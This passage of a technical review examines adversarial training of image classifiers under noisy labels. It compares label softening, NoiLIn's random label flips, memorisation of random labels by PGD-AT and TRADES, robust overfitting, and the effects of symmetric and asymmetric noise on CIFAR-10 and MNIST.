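| Self-guided refinement (Yu and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, PGD-AT | 47.7 / 40.2 | 51.2 / 50.2 |
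| | CIFAR-10, TRADES | 49.0 / 46.8 | 50.7 / 50.1 |
| | CIFAR-100, PGD-AT | 22.7 / 18.1 | 27.5 / 26.7 |

Softening helps mostly late in training, when it largely prevents robust overfitting. TRADES gains less than PGD-AT, which makes sense because it applies the label to the unchanged image. But its consistency term still penalizes differences between the predictions on the original and perturbed images, which by this argument is wrong whenever the perturbation has changed the true probabilities.

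Ordinary label smoothing, which gives every wrong class the same small share of the probability, is less effective. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, it reached 48.4% at the best checkpoint and 44.6% at the last.

### What softening does to a label that was wrong from the start

Dong and colleagues ran their main experiments with the datasets' original labels. The closest they came to testing wrong labels was with a synthetic set that blended each CIFAR-10 image with one from another class but kept the first image's label. They used this set to check whether one temperature and one mixing ratio suit most images, and found that the best values were close together.

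Yu and colleagues injected noise by assigning 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels uniformly at random, which makes about 36% wrong. With one-hot labels, training accuracy approached 100%, so the network had fitted the wrong labels too. With refined labels, training accuracy stayed at or below the share of untouched labels, and accuracy on clean test images rose steadily. They do not specify whether this training was adversarial, so the result may not carry over to adversarial training. They also claim tolerance to asymmetric noise, but only if the best classifier has zero risk, and they tested only symmetric noise.

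The two methods treat a wrong label differently. Suppose a dog is labelled "cat" and the network gives 90% to "dog" and 10% to "cat". Automatic calibration with λ = 0.8 produces a target of 72% dog, which nearly relabels the image. For self-guided refinement, $r$ = 0.2 gave the best robust accuracy on the original labels, and with that setting the target is still 82% cat. The softened target alone would not explain why the network didn't fit the wrong labels, unless the noise experiment used a higher $r$. Both methods also need the network's prediction to be right, because they reinforce the wrong label if the network has already memorised it.

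### NoiLIn: wrong labels on purpose

In *NoiLIn*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021) go further and add wrong labels to a clean dataset. Their preliminary experiments on CIFAR-10 separate the two places where a wrong label enters PGD-AT.

They first flipped labels only in the inner maximisation, so the attack used a wrong label and training used the right one. As the share of flipped labels rose from 5% to 50%, natural accuracy rose and robust accuracy fell. Pair flips had the same effect as symmetric flips. As with the dog labelled "cat", such an attack pushes the image further into its true class. These images had almost the same cross-entropy on their correct labels as unchanged images, so the network was in effect training on a mixture of adversarial and ordinary images.

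Next they flipped labels only in the outer minimisation. The attack was now effective, but the network sometimes learned from a wrong label. Symmetric flips raised robust accuracy in the last epochs, and the gain grew with the flip rate up to the 30% they tested, but higher rates destabilised training.

Pair flipping also reduced the late decline, but its gain under the CW attack was misleading. In a later run with the full method, flips raised last-epoch accuracy from 45.12% to 56.27% under CW, but only from 43.30% to 46.59% under AutoAttack. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that pair flips shrink the margin between the score of the correct class and that of the highest-scoring wrong class. The CW loss is based on this margin, so it starts near zero and gives the attack too little gradient to follow.

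Using the same flipped label in both places, as happens with a real labelling error, worked much like flipping only the training label. Flipping different images in the two places slightly reduced robustness.

The full method, NoiLIn, draws new flips at the start of every epoch and adjusts their rate:

1. Start with 5% of the labels flipped.
2. After each epoch, measure accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack on 1,000 held-out images with clean labels.
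3. If the total over the latest window of epochs is lower than the total over the window one epoch earlier, multiply the rate by 1.1 for PGD-AT or 1.05 for TRADES.
4. Stop raising it at 60% for PGD-AT or 40% for TRADES.

The two windows in step 3 share all but one epoch each, so with the published settings the test only checks whether accuracy is lower than it was eleven epochs ago.

For PGD-AT on a wide network, NoiLIn raised AutoAttack accuracy from 51.06% to 52.50% at the best checkpoint and from 45.29% to 50.62% at the last. TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation already lost little robust accuracy late in training. NoiLIn hardly changed its best robust accuracy (55.88% to 56.12%), but raised natural accuracy at that checkpoint from 84.48% to 86.69%.

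Zhang, Xu and colleagues also applied NoiLIn to CIFAR-10 sets that already contained up to 50% symmetric noise. It did better than PGD-AT at every noise rate, even though it added label errors. If 30% of labels are already wrong and NoiLIn flips 20% of all labels at random, about 43% are wrong in each epoch. The comparison includes no method that removes or corrects the existing errors, so NoiLIn may still be a poor choice when someone could fix them.

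### Why fresh flips differ from fixed errors

When the noise is redrawn each epoch at a constant 40%, an image keeps its right label in about 72 of 120 epochs and receives each of the nine wrong ones in about five. The right label is therefore by far the most frequent for every image, and the network never sees one wrong label often enough to memorise it. With 40% fixed noise, 20,000 images carry the same wrong label in all 120 epochs, so the network can reduce its training loss by memorising those labels.

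If fresh label flips enter only the training loss, the cross-entropy gradient averaged over many epochs is exactly that of a smoothed label. Yet when Zhang, Xu and colleagues smoothed the labels on the same schedule as NoiLIn, ResNet-18 finished at 45.23% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 47.93% for NoiLIn. So the randomness itself seems to help. They attribute this to more varied training data but say they cannot fully explain it.

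*Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) gives some theoretical support by deriving a regularising effect for standard training with the Adam optimiser when fresh noise is added to the label at every step. However, the analysis assumes noise that averages to zero, unlike class flips, and does not include adversarial examples.

### Softer labels for harder images

More recent methods no longer soften all labels equally. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* varies the softness by class to make robustness more even between classes. In *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) instead extend the label with entries for the transformation applied to the image. On ImageNet, error under a 40-step PGD attack fell from 70.32% to 32.70%. They did not test with AutoAttack, which is needed to confirm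 a gain of that size.

In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) soften each label according to the difficulty of its image. For the first 90 epochs, their method records how often the network misclassifies each unchanged image. The images it misclassified most often then get the softest labels, and the easiest keep their one-hot labels. With PGD-AT on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under A³, an adaptive version of AutoAttack, from 51.80% to 54.03%. Spreading the same total smoothing evenly over all images gave 51.99%.

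### Correct labels that look wrong

The difficulty score of Lee and colleagues is close to what a detector of wrong labels would use, but they apply it to CIFAR-10, whose labels are mostly right. When they left the 5,000 hardest images out of training, the network's robust accuracy on those images was about 0%, compared with up to 100% when they were included. To a detector, these correct labels would look much like errors the network has memorised.

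An attack can make a correctly labelled example look mislabelled. Suppose a network gives "dog" a probability of 95% on a correctly labelled picture and 40% on its adversarial version. The loss on the given label rises from 0.05 to 0.92, so a small-loss rule applied to adversarial images might flag it. If "cat" is now the most probable class, relabelling would replace a correct label with a wrong one. The relabelling algorithm of Zhu and colleagues avoids this mistake by measuring the loss on the unchanged image.

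The first NoiLIn experiment suggests another way to check for wrong labels. An attack makes an image more ambiguous only when the given label is right, so a confident prediction of another class on the adversarial image would be better evidence of a wrong label than a low probability for the given one. Zhang, Xu and colleagues did not test this as a detector, and it could fail where an attack makes the network confidently wrong.

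False alarms on hard images are also difficult to notice. When Lee and colleagues gave the 5,000 hardest images random labels, natural accuracy fell but robust accuracy barely changed. Random labels on the 5,000 easiest images reduced both. A relabelling method could therefore spoil thousands of correct labels without visibly reducing robust accuracy, so its evaluation should include natural accuracy and the precision of its corrections.

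## Does adversarial training fit wrong labels?

Adversarial training does fit wrong labels, but it usually fits them later than correct ones. Relabelling during training works only if the network leaves most wrong labels unfitted, whereas tolerant losses and softened labels are useful mainly if it would otherwise fit them. The published results seem to support both assumptions. PGD-AT cannot fit CIFAR-10 when all the labels are random, but TRADES can. With 40% of the labels wrong, Zhu and colleagues saw no obvious overfitting, whereas Chen and colleagues saw robust accuracy fall by up to 29 points. Much of this conflict comes from differences in which objective each team used, how long they trained and which accuracy they measured.

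### Entirely random labels

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, replaced every CIFAR-10 label with one drawn at random from all ten classes. Some labels are still correct by chance, but about 90% are wrong, as *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) calculates for this procedure. The correct labels do not help because nothing distinguishes them from the rest, so the network can reach high training accuracy only by memorising individual images.

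The experiments used a wide 28-layer network, ten-step PGD and the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. With the true labels, PGD-AT and TRADES both reached almost 100% training accuracy on unchanged and attacked images. With random labels, TRADES again reached almost 100% on both, but PGD-AT failed to converge. The same difference appeared with two other network architectures and on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, although TRADES fell somewhat short of 100% on SVHN.

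A network can therefore learn a wrong label throughout the box around an image, at least as far as a ten-step attack can tell. This fits the distances that Yang and colleagues measured, which leave room for every CIFAR-10 image to have its own label. However, the result depends on how the network is regularised. Dong, Xu and colleagues report these accuracies for TRADES:

| Labels | Data augmentation and weight decay | Training accuracy, natural / robust | Test accuracy, natural / robust |
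|---|---|---|---|
| True | No | 99.73 / 99.65 | 77.53 / 37.47 |
| True | Yes | 99.50 / 97.28 | 84.26 / 49.16 |
| Random | No | 99.80 / 99.55 | 9.79 / 0.15 |
| Random | Yes | 99.25 / 69.62 | 9.67 / 0.24 |

They conclude that regularisation does not significantly affect memorisation, which is true for unchanged images but not for attacked ones. Under attack, data augmentation and weight decay together lower training accuracy by 30 points with random labels but by only about two with true labels. Most adversarial training uses both techniques, so the "almost 100%" figure overstates how robustly TRADES would fit random labels in practice.

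### Why PGD-AT fails where TRADES succeeds

Dong, Xu and colleagues could not make PGD-AT converge on random labels by using larger networks, a one-step attack, other optimisers or different learning rates. It converged when they reduced the perturbation limit to 1/255, but not at 2/255 or above.

They attribute the failure to unstable gradients. Write $\mathcal{J}(\theta)$ for the PGD-AT loss on an image, which is the highest cross-entropy within the allowed range, and $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ for the cross-entropy on the unchanged image. Suppose that moving the image by some distance changes the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the parameters by at most $K$ times that distance. Then, for any two parameter settings,

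$$\|\nabla\mathcal{J}(\theta_1)-\nabla\mathcal{J}(\theta_2)\| \le \|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)-\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_2)\| + 2\varepsilon K$$

The proof is short. The attack moves the image by at most $\varepsilon$, so the gradient on the attacked image differs from the gradient on the original by at most $\varepsilon K$. This holds at both $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, which gives the extra $2\varepsilon K$.

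The extra term does not shrink as the two parameter settings approach each other. In standard training, a small update changes the gradient only slightly, so the next update goes in much the same direction. In PGD-AT, the same small update can lead the attack to a different perturbation, and the gradient may jump. With true labels, the jumps presumably average out because the thousands of images in a class, such as dogs, still move the parameters in a common direction, whereas images with random labels do not.

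The theorem gives only an upper bound, so it allows such jumps but does not prove that they happen. It also does not show that TRADES is more stable. Dong, Xu and colleagues derive a similar bound for TRADES, with an extra term of $2\beta\varepsilon K'$, and acknowledge that they cannot compare $K$ with $K'$.

Their measurements are better evidence. Near the initial parameters, a small parameter change altered the PGD-AT gradient abruptly, while the gradients of TRADES and plain cross-entropy changed more smoothly. PGD-AT gradients on the same data were also less similar from one epoch to the next. TRADES starts with an easier task because the cross-entropy on unchanged images initially dominates its loss. During the first 25 epochs on random labels, its natural training accuracy began to rise while its robust training accuracy did not. The network thus memorised the labels of the unchanged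 images first and only later extended each label to the box of perturbed images around it.

To test this explanation, Dong, Xu and colleagues gave PGD-AT the same easier start:

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathcal{L}(f(x),y) + \gamma\max_{x'}\mathcal{L}(f(x'),y)$$

As γ rose gradually from 0 to 1, training on random labels converged. This is the strongest evidence for their account, because at γ = 1 the loss is exactly the PGD-AT loss. Parameters that fit random labels under that loss therefore exist, but ordinary PGD-AT fails to reach them.

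This failure does not mean that adversarial training resists wrong labels. PGD-AT also failed to converge at a nominal noise rate of 80%. With random replacement from all ten classes, that rate makes 72% of the labels wrong and leaves 28% correct. Each wrong class gets only 8%, so the correct label is still by far the most common, but PGD-AT did not learn it. At lower noise rates it did converge, and test accuracy peaked before the network had fitted the noisy training set. Enough correct labels apparently keep the gradients stable, which also lets the network fit the wrong labels later.

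### Robust overfitting and double overfitting

Robust overfitting, in which robust test accuracy falls while robust training accuracy still rises, happens even with correct labels. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that PGD-AT on CIFAR-10 reached its best robust accuracy, 56.8%, shortly after the first learning-rate cut at epoch 100, and finished at 48.6%. TRADES fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. Lowering the learning rate more gradually smoothed the curve but did not prevent the decline, and it reduced the best robust accuracy.

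The decline coincides with the network fitting hard images. Lee and colleagues tracked the 10,000 hardest and the 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 training images separately. After the learning-rate cut, robust training accuracy on the hard images began to rise just as robust test accuracy began to fall, while accuracy on the easy images stayed the same. Both changes were larger with a larger ε. Images that are hard for one network also tend to be hard for another. When Dong, Xu and colleagues trained two networks from different random seeds, the rank correlation between the two networks' losses on attacked training images was 0.85.

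Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, selected such images more strictly. They trained 60 networks of each architecture, using six methods and ten random seeds, and looked for training images that all 60 misclassified at their most robust epoch. They found 5,217 for ResNet-18 but 1,559 for a much larger network, so most of the ResNet-18 images are too hard for that network rather than mislabelled. They also prove that when a simplified two-layer network learns from another network's predictions, confident targets on images it cannot learn force it to memorise noise, which causes robust overfitting. The targets in this model favour the correct class, so memorisation can do harm even when the label is right.

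Wrong labels add many more examples that a network can fit only by memorising them. Chen and colleagues found that natural test accuracy then declines as well, which they call double overfitting. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18 under symmetric noise.

| Objective | Wrong labels | Natural accuracy, best / last | 20-step PGD accuracy, best / last |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 0% | 86.18 / 85.73 | 51.76 / 44.25 |
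| | 20% | 81.77 / 76.88 | 49.91 / 32.24 |
| | 40% | 77.25 / 69.21 | 47.96 / 29.77 |
| TRADES | 0% | 86.67 / 86.67 | 59.95 / 55.57 |
| | 20% | 81.37 / 74.76 | 56.71 / 39.74 |
| | 40% | 75.80 / 60.23 | 54.80 / 26.12 |
| MART | 0% | 86.72 / 86.69 | 50.13 / 45.28 |
| | 20% | 78.96 / 74.11 | 48.01 / 37.07 |
| | 40% | 74.97 / 54.54 | 45.82 / 22.89 |

Label noise reduces robust accuracy mostly late in training. For PGD-AT, going from correct labels to 40% noise lowers robust accuracy by 3.8 points at the best checkpoint and 14.5 at the last. Wrong labels explain only part of the decline between the two checkpoints, which is 18.2 points at 40% noise and 7.5 with correct labels.

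At 40% noise, TRADES is more robust than PGD-AT at the best checkpoint but less robust at the last, so it loses more robustness during training. This fits the experiments with random labels, in which models trained with TRADES memorised the labels more easily. But Chen and colleagues do not report training accuracy on the mislabelled images, so the link to memorisation is indirect.

Comparisons between noise rates are less reliable because Chen and colleagues varied the initial learning rate to avoid what they call gradient collapse. This may be the same instability that Dong, Xu and colleagues describe, but neither group tested this. Chen and colleagues' TRADES result with correct labels is also implausibly high, but an error of several points would not explain the fall of almost 29 points at 40% noise.

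### Why did Zhu and colleagues see no obvious overfitting?

Zhu and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with up to 40% symmetric noise. Their weight decay was the same as that of Chen and colleagues, and their ten-step attack was almost identical. The remaining differences are these:

| | Zhu and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | PGD-AT | PGD-AT, TRADES and MART |
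| Length of training | 100 epochs | 200 epochs |
| Initial learning rate | 0.1 | 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1 |
| Learning-rate cuts | Epochs 30 and 60 | Probably epochs 100 and 150 |
| Evidence about overfitting | Plots of natural test accuracy | Natural and robust accuracy, best and last |

The cuts for Chen and colleagues are an inference, since they say only that they basically follow the settings of Rice and colleagues.

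The choice of metric probably explains much of the disagreement. Zhu and colleagues base their claim of "no obvious overfitting" on natural accuracy, which falls much less than robust accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that for PGD-AT with 20% noise, natural accuracy fell by 4.9 points and robust accuracy by 17.7. Zhu and colleagues also plot test accuracy under 20-step PGD, but do not discuss whether it declines. Rice and colleagues found robust overfitting even with correct labels, so we cannot extend the claim to robust accuracy.

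The decline in accuracy also depends on the training objective. At 40% noise, natural accuracy fell by 8.0 points with PGD-AT, 15.6 with TRADES and 20.4 with MART. Zhu and colleagues used only PGD-AT, which had the smallest decline. They also compared it with standard training, whose accuracy falls steeply, so a drop of a few points may not have been obvious by comparison.

Training length is a less convincing explanation than the 100-epoch difference suggests, because most of the extra epochs probably come before the longer run's first learning-rate cut, when the network has not yet begun to fit the hardest images. After the first cut, Zhu and colleagues trained for 70 epochs and Chen and colleagues probably for 100. The additional 30 could still matter, because the network in the shorter run was still slowly fitting more wrong labels when training stopped. Zhu and colleagues also trained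 a wide network for 120 epochs, again without obvious overfitting in natural accuracy, but that run was only 20 epochs longer and used a smaller weight decay.

Neither team varied only the schedule, so the separate effects of training length, initial learning rate and the timing of the learning-rate cuts remain untested. A useful experiment would train PGD-AT on the same noisy labels under both schedules, for 200 epochs each, and record natural and robust test accuracy and, for the mislabelled training images, accuracy measured against their wrong labels. If accuracy on the wrong labels rises as test accuracy falls under both schedules, the two papers describe different stages of the same process.

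### How fitted wrong labels make a network vulnerable

Robust accuracy falls much more than natural accuracy partly because the network memorises wrong labels. In *How benign is benign overfitting?*, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020) identify this memorisation as one cause of adversarial vulnerability. If a network has fitted an image of a dog labelled "cat", an attacker can take a nearby image of another dog and move it towards the mislabelled one until the prediction changes. The network may still classify the unaltered image correctly, so natural accuracy hardly suffers.

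Their theorem supposes that a number $N$ of small balls of radius ρ cover a share $c_1$ of the data, that each ball contains images of only one class, and that each has a probability of at least $c_2/N$. If a share η of the labels is wrong and the training set has at least

$$m \ge \frac{N}{\eta\,c_2}\log\frac{N}{\delta}$$

examples, then with probability $1-\delta$ every ball contains a mislabelled one. Any two points in a ball are at most 2ρ apart. A classifier that fits all the training labels therefore has an error of at least $c_1$ under attacks of size 2ρ.

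For example, suppose 100 equally likely balls cover all the data and 10% of the labels are wrong. With δ = 0.05, about 7,600 training examples are enough to make every image vulnerable.

The distances measured by Yang and colleagues show that real images do not form such tight groups. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* removes the assumption about single-class balls, but by the paper's own calculation, its theorem would need more than $10^{784}$ examples to explain an effect already visible with 50,000 MNIST images. The paper also constructs a distribution on which a classifier can fit the wrong labels and remain robust. The theory therefore shows how memorisation can cause vulnerability, but the size of the effect on images must depend on how networks generalise. For overparameterised linear models, *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial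 Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) proves that a standard way of fitting noisy data exactly can give low ordinary error and still leave the model vulnerable.

Experiments by Sanyal and colleagues support the proposed mechanism. They made a training set by adding random noise to copies of one image of a 0 and one of a 1, then flipped some labels. Once standard training had fitted all the labels, successful adversarial examples clustered around the mislabelled training examples of the opposite class. In one setting, adversarial error rose sharply with the share of flipped labels while test error stayed near zero. At iteration 20, when the network had learned the correctly labelled examples but not the mislabelled ones, far fewer attacks succeeded than at iteration 160.

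In an experiment by Sanyal and colleagues, adversarial training fitted most of the wrong labels. They gave random labels to 15% of MNIST. Standard training fitted the whole set, while the adversarially trained network misclassified 997 training images, of which 994 had randomised labels. They take this as evidence that robust training ignores label noise. But 15% of the 60,000 training images is 9,000, of which about 8,100 would have a wrong label after a random draw from ten classes. The network had therefore fitted about 7,100 wrong labels, or 88%. Using its training errors to detect wrong labels would give a precision of almost 100% but a recall of only about 12%.

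Zhu and colleagues found a wide gap between correct and wrong labels on MNIST, so the result probably depends on the network and the training settings. Sanyal and colleagues also report that adversarial training and TRADES fitted none of the examples they show of labelling errors already present in MNIST and CIFAR-10. But they looked for errors by inspecting the training images that the robust networks misclassified, so they would have missed any wrong label that the networks had fitted.

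### When to read a detector

A detector that compares the given label with the network's prediction needs a network that has learned the classes but has not yet memorised the exceptions. With a stepwise learning-rate schedule, the safest time to run it is towards the end of the first phase, just before the first cut. Predictions may be more accurate a few epochs after the cut, when robust test accuracy peaks, but by then the network has begun to fit the hard images. Lee and colleagues' difficulty score depends less on the choice of epoch because it adds up an image's errors over training.

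An epoch number from one learning-rate schedule does not apply to another. Epoch 60 comes well before the first learning-rate cut if that cut is at epoch 100, but Zhu and colleagues had already cut the rate twice by epoch 60. A detector should also save its scores throughout training, because a low loss at the last checkpoint may mean only that the network has memorised the label.

With data augmentation and weight decay, TRADES fitted 99% of the random labels on unchanged images but only 70% under attack. Since the network memorises labels on unchanged images first, a detector that uses those images may stop working sooner than one that uses attacked images. However, under attack the network can also misclassify hard images that are correctly labelled.

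Held-out images can help to find the right epoch even if their labels have the same symmetric noise as the training set. If $A$ is the natural accuracy on correct labels, the expected accuracy on the noisy ones is

$$A_{\text{noisy}} = (1-\eta)A + \frac{\eta}{K-1}(1-A)$$

As long as η is below $(K-1)/K$, the two accuracies rise and fall together. With ten classes and 40% noise, the 8.0-point decline of PGD-AT would appear as a fall from 47.4% to 42.9%. The standard error on 5,000 held-out images is about 0.7 points, so this fall would be easy to see. Robust accuracy often falls earlier and further, so it is also worth measuring, though this requires attacking the held-out images at each check.

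## Which noise pattern does more harm?

In adversarial training, symmetric noise usually does more damage than asymmetric noise, at least late in training. The network memorises more of the wrong labels when they are spread over all classes, and its robust accuracy falls further. In standard training, asymmetric noise seems to do more damage when both datasets contain the same number of errors. Memorisation and lost accuracy need separate measurements because a network can also learn a consistent error as a general rule, which lowers accuracy without any memorisation. Pair-flipped labels are harder to detect by their loss, even though the network fits fewer of them.

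### Adversarially trained networks fit fewer pair-flipped labels

Zhu and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and MNIST with 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the labels wrong. They generated both symmetric and pair-flipping noise with the method from *Co-teaching*, which flips labels in every class, so a given percentage should mean the same number of errors under either pattern. At the same noise rate, the adversarially trained networks' predictions matched fewer of the wrong labels under pair flipping than under symmetric noise. They report these results only as curves, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

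On MNIST, wrong labels reduce natural test accuracy only slightly under either pattern. The enlarged part of the plot covers accuracies from about 99.2% to 99.5% for pair flipping and from 98.0% to 99.5% for symmetric noise, but the symmetric enlargement starts 20 epochs earlier and so includes less-trained networks.

This measurement can understate the effect of pair flipping, because it counts a wrong label as fitted only if the network gives that class the highest probability. Suppose 40% of cats are labelled "deer" and the network gives every cat a 40% probability of being a deer and a 60% probability of being a cat. The wrong labels have influenced the network, but the measurement counts none of them as fitted.

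### Robust accuracy at the end of training

Chen and colleagues report test accuracy for similar-class swaps, such as truck and automobile. With a nominal 40% of labels wrong, robust accuracy under 20-step PGD fell from 48.5% at the best checkpoint to 38.3% at the last for PGD-AT, and from 50.5% to 40.6% for TRADES. Symmetric noise at the same nominal rate caused a much larger decline:

| Objective | Symmetric 20%, best / last | Asymmetric, nominal 40%, best / last | Symmetric 40%, best / last |
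|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 49.91 / 32.24 | 48.49 / 38.27 | 47.96 / 29.77 |
| TRADES | 56.71 / 39.74 | 50.46 / 40.62 | 54.80 / 26.12 |
| MART | 48.01 / 37.07 | 47.97 / 39.68 | 45.82 / 22.89 |

At the nominal 40% rate, asymmetric noise produces fewer errors than symmetric noise, because the swaps probably make only about 32% of all labels wrong. This cannot explain the difference in robustness at the last epoch, because networks trained with 20% symmetric noise had even fewer wrong labels and were still less robust than those trained with 40% asymmetric noise on all three objectives. Even if the code of Chen and colleagues uses the more common one-way map, which would make the true asymmetric rate 20%, networks trained with asymmetric noise would be slightly more robust than those trained with symmetric noise at the same rate.

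Natural accuracy depends more on the number of errors. Under asymmetric noise, it was 73.7% for PGD-AT, 70.9% for TRADES and 71.9% for MART at the last epoch. Interpolating the symmetric results to a rate of 32% gives about 72%, 66% and 62%, so asymmetric noise again appears less harmful. But if the true asymmetric rate were 20%, the networks trained with asymmetric noise would be two to four points worse than those trained with symmetric noise.

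At the best checkpoint, the noise pattern makes little difference to the robust accuracy of PGD-AT. For TRADES, the effect depends on the attack. At a nominal noise rate of 40%, asymmetric noise gives lower accuracy than symmetric noise under 20-step PGD, but higher accuracy under AutoAttack (47.67% against 45.68%). The advantage of asymmetric noise therefore appears mainly late in training, when networks memorise, which fits the curves of Zhu and colleagues. Part of the difference may come from the initial learning rate, which Chen and colleagues adjusted to the noise.

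With their own method, NRAT, the order reverses on simpler images, and asymmetric noise does more harm. At 40% noise, natural accuracy on MNIST was 82.87% with asymmetric noise and 99.44% with symmetric noise. On FashionMNIST, the figures were 66.64% and 80.77%. In both cases, the best and last checkpoints differ by less than 0.2 points, so late memorisation is not the cause. At 20% asymmetric noise, natural accuracy was the same as with correct labels on MNIST and only 0.7 points lower on FashionMNIST.

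Accuracy would drop by about 16 points if the network misclassified almost every example of one or two of the ten classes, but Chen and colleagues do not report accuracy by class. The noise pattern alone is unlikely to have caused the drop, because the PGD-AT networks of Zhu and colleagues stayed near 99% on MNIST under 40% pair flipping. NRAT's tolerant loss is a more likely cause, since its guarantee depends on conditions that asymmetric noise can violate. The perturbation limit may also have contributed. Chen and colleagues used 0.3, whereas Zhu and colleagues state a limit of 0.031, which seems to apply to their MNIST runs too.

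### Standard training shows the opposite order

Chen and colleagues remark that asymmetric noise is generally the harder kind in standard training, but they did not test this. Results at nominal rates seem to contradict them. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *BadLabel*, trained a network of the ResNet-18 type on CIFAR-10 with ordinary cross-entropy and obtained these accuracies on clean test images:

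| Noise | Best | Last |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric 20% | 85.21 | 82.55 |
| Symmetric 40% | 79.90 | 64.79 |
| Asymmetric, nominal 40% | 85.22 | 77.04 |

Asymmetric noise looks much milder than symmetric noise at 40%, but the two rates may not be comparable. *Introducing Fractional Classification Loss for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes the similar-class map as standard for CIFAR-10, and this map changes labels in only half the classes. It describes a similar map for MNIST that changes five digits, for example turning some 7s into 1s. If Zhang, Song and colleagues also used the CIFAR-10 map, only 20% of their labels were wrong, and their result should be compared with 20% symmetric noise. The best accuracies are then almost identical, but final accuracy is 5.5 points lower under asymmetric noise, as the remark of Chen and colleagues would suggest.

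*CARE* (2026) tests uniform noise and pair flipping at the same 40% rate on a version of CIFAR-100 in which some classes have far more images than others. Without the paper's own correction method, accuracy was 70.8% with uniform noise and 67.0% with pair flipping. Uniform noise at 60% gave 65.3%, so by interpolation 40% pair flipping did about as much harm as 54% uniform noise.

A simple voting model shows why consistent errors can be worse. Suppose a classifier gives a new picture of a dog the most common label among the five most similar training pictures. All five really show dogs, but each dog picture has a 40% chance of being mislabelled. Under pair flipping, all the mislabelled dogs get the same wrong label, which wins whenever at least three of the five pictures carry it. This happens 32% of the time. Under symmetric noise, the wrong votes are split among nine classes, and a wrong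 label wins only about 12% of the time.

### Why adversarial training reverses it

The voting model leaves out how strongly the loss pushes a network to memorise. Consider a network that recognises every true class but cannot tell which labels are wrong. Its best strategy is to predict each label with the frequency at which it occurs in that class. With a share η of wrong labels, its average cross-entropy is then

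$$H_{\text{pair}} = -(1-\eta)\log(1-\eta) - \eta\log\eta, \qquad H_{\text{sym}} = H_{\text{pair}} + \eta\log(K-1)$$

With ten classes and 40% noise, the loss is 0.67 under pair flipping and 1.55 under symmetric noise. Memorising every label would reduce either loss to zero, so memorisation would lower the loss more than twice as much under symmetric noise.

Single mislabelled images show the same difference. Under pair flipping, the network gives the wrong label a probability of 40%, so the loss on that image is 0.92 and the gradient with respect to the given label's score has a size of 0.60. Under symmetric noise, where the errors are scattered across classes, the probability is only 4.4%. The loss rises to 3.11 and the gradient to 0.96, so each wrong label has a stronger effect on the network.

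Standard training can fit almost any label easily, so it eventually memorises both kinds of wrong label. Memorising a wrong label is harder in adversarial training because the model has to predict that label throughout the box around the image, and the smaller gain from doing so under pair flipping may not be enough to overcome the difficulty. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation directly, but it is consistent with the lower fit on pair-flipped labels and the smaller late decline under similar-class swaps.

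Consistent errors should also make the model easier to attack. Before any memorisation, the true class leads its partner by 60% to 40% under pair flipping, whereas it leads every other class by 60% to 4.4% under symmetric noise. An attack should therefore need a smaller change in the scores to reverse the prediction under pair flipping. However, Chen and colleagues' results show no consistent loss of robustness from asymmetric noise at the best checkpoint.

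### One shifted boundary or many isolated pockets

When a network memorises scattered wrong labels, pockets of wrong predictions can form around those images, and Sanyal and colleagues found that an attacker can push a nearby, correctly classified image into one. Under symmetric noise, the pockets around a class of images belong to nine other classes, so the attacker has many directions to choose from. The consistent errors of asymmetric noise could instead move the whole boundary between two classes, so that the network misclassifies ambiguous images without memorising any of them.

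Whether the boundary moves depends on the direction of the errors. Take an ambiguous picture that is a truck with probability $a$ and an automobile with probability $b = 1-a$. If 40% of trucks are labelled "automobile" and no automobiles are mislabelled, a network that follows the labels will answer "truck" only when

$$0.6\,a > b + 0.4\,a \;\Longleftrightarrow\; a > 5b$$

To be classified as a truck, the picture must be at least 83% truck, instead of 50%. Pair flipping, which also relabels part of the second class, moves the threshold between neighbouring classes to 75%. But if trucks and automobiles are exchanged at the same rate in both directions, the condition becomes $0.6a + 0.4b > 0.4a + 0.6b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the picture's truck and automobile shares. This simplifies to $a > b$, so the boundary doesn't move.

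The two-way flips that Chen and colleagues describe should therefore cause no systematic shift in the boundary, which may partly explain why they did relatively little harm. One-way flips could be worse, particularly under attack, because images of the class being mislabelled would lie closer to the boundary. A fair test would compare one-way and two-way flips between the same classes, with the same total number of errors, and report robust accuracy for each class.

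Similarity between the classes could also matter, in two opposite ways. Trucks and automobiles share many features, so a network may easily fit a truck labelled "automobile", which would increase memorisation. But attacks probably already make the network mistake many trucks for automobiles, so a wrong label of this kind would reduce robustness less. The curves of Zhu and colleagues suggest that similarity isn't necessary for low memorisation, because their pair flips follow the class numbering and mostly pair dissimilar classes, such as horse and ship. No experiment here has measured how many wrong labels adversarial training fits when the classes are similar.

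### Does it matter which images are mislabelled?

Symmetric noise and pair flipping differ in the label that a mislabelled image receives, but in both, the mislabelled images are random within each class. With only two classes, the patterns are identical. The theory in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, by Paleka and Sanyal, covers two classes, so it cannot rank them. Paleka and Sanyal instead analyse how much more harm label errors do when someone chooses which examples to mislabel.

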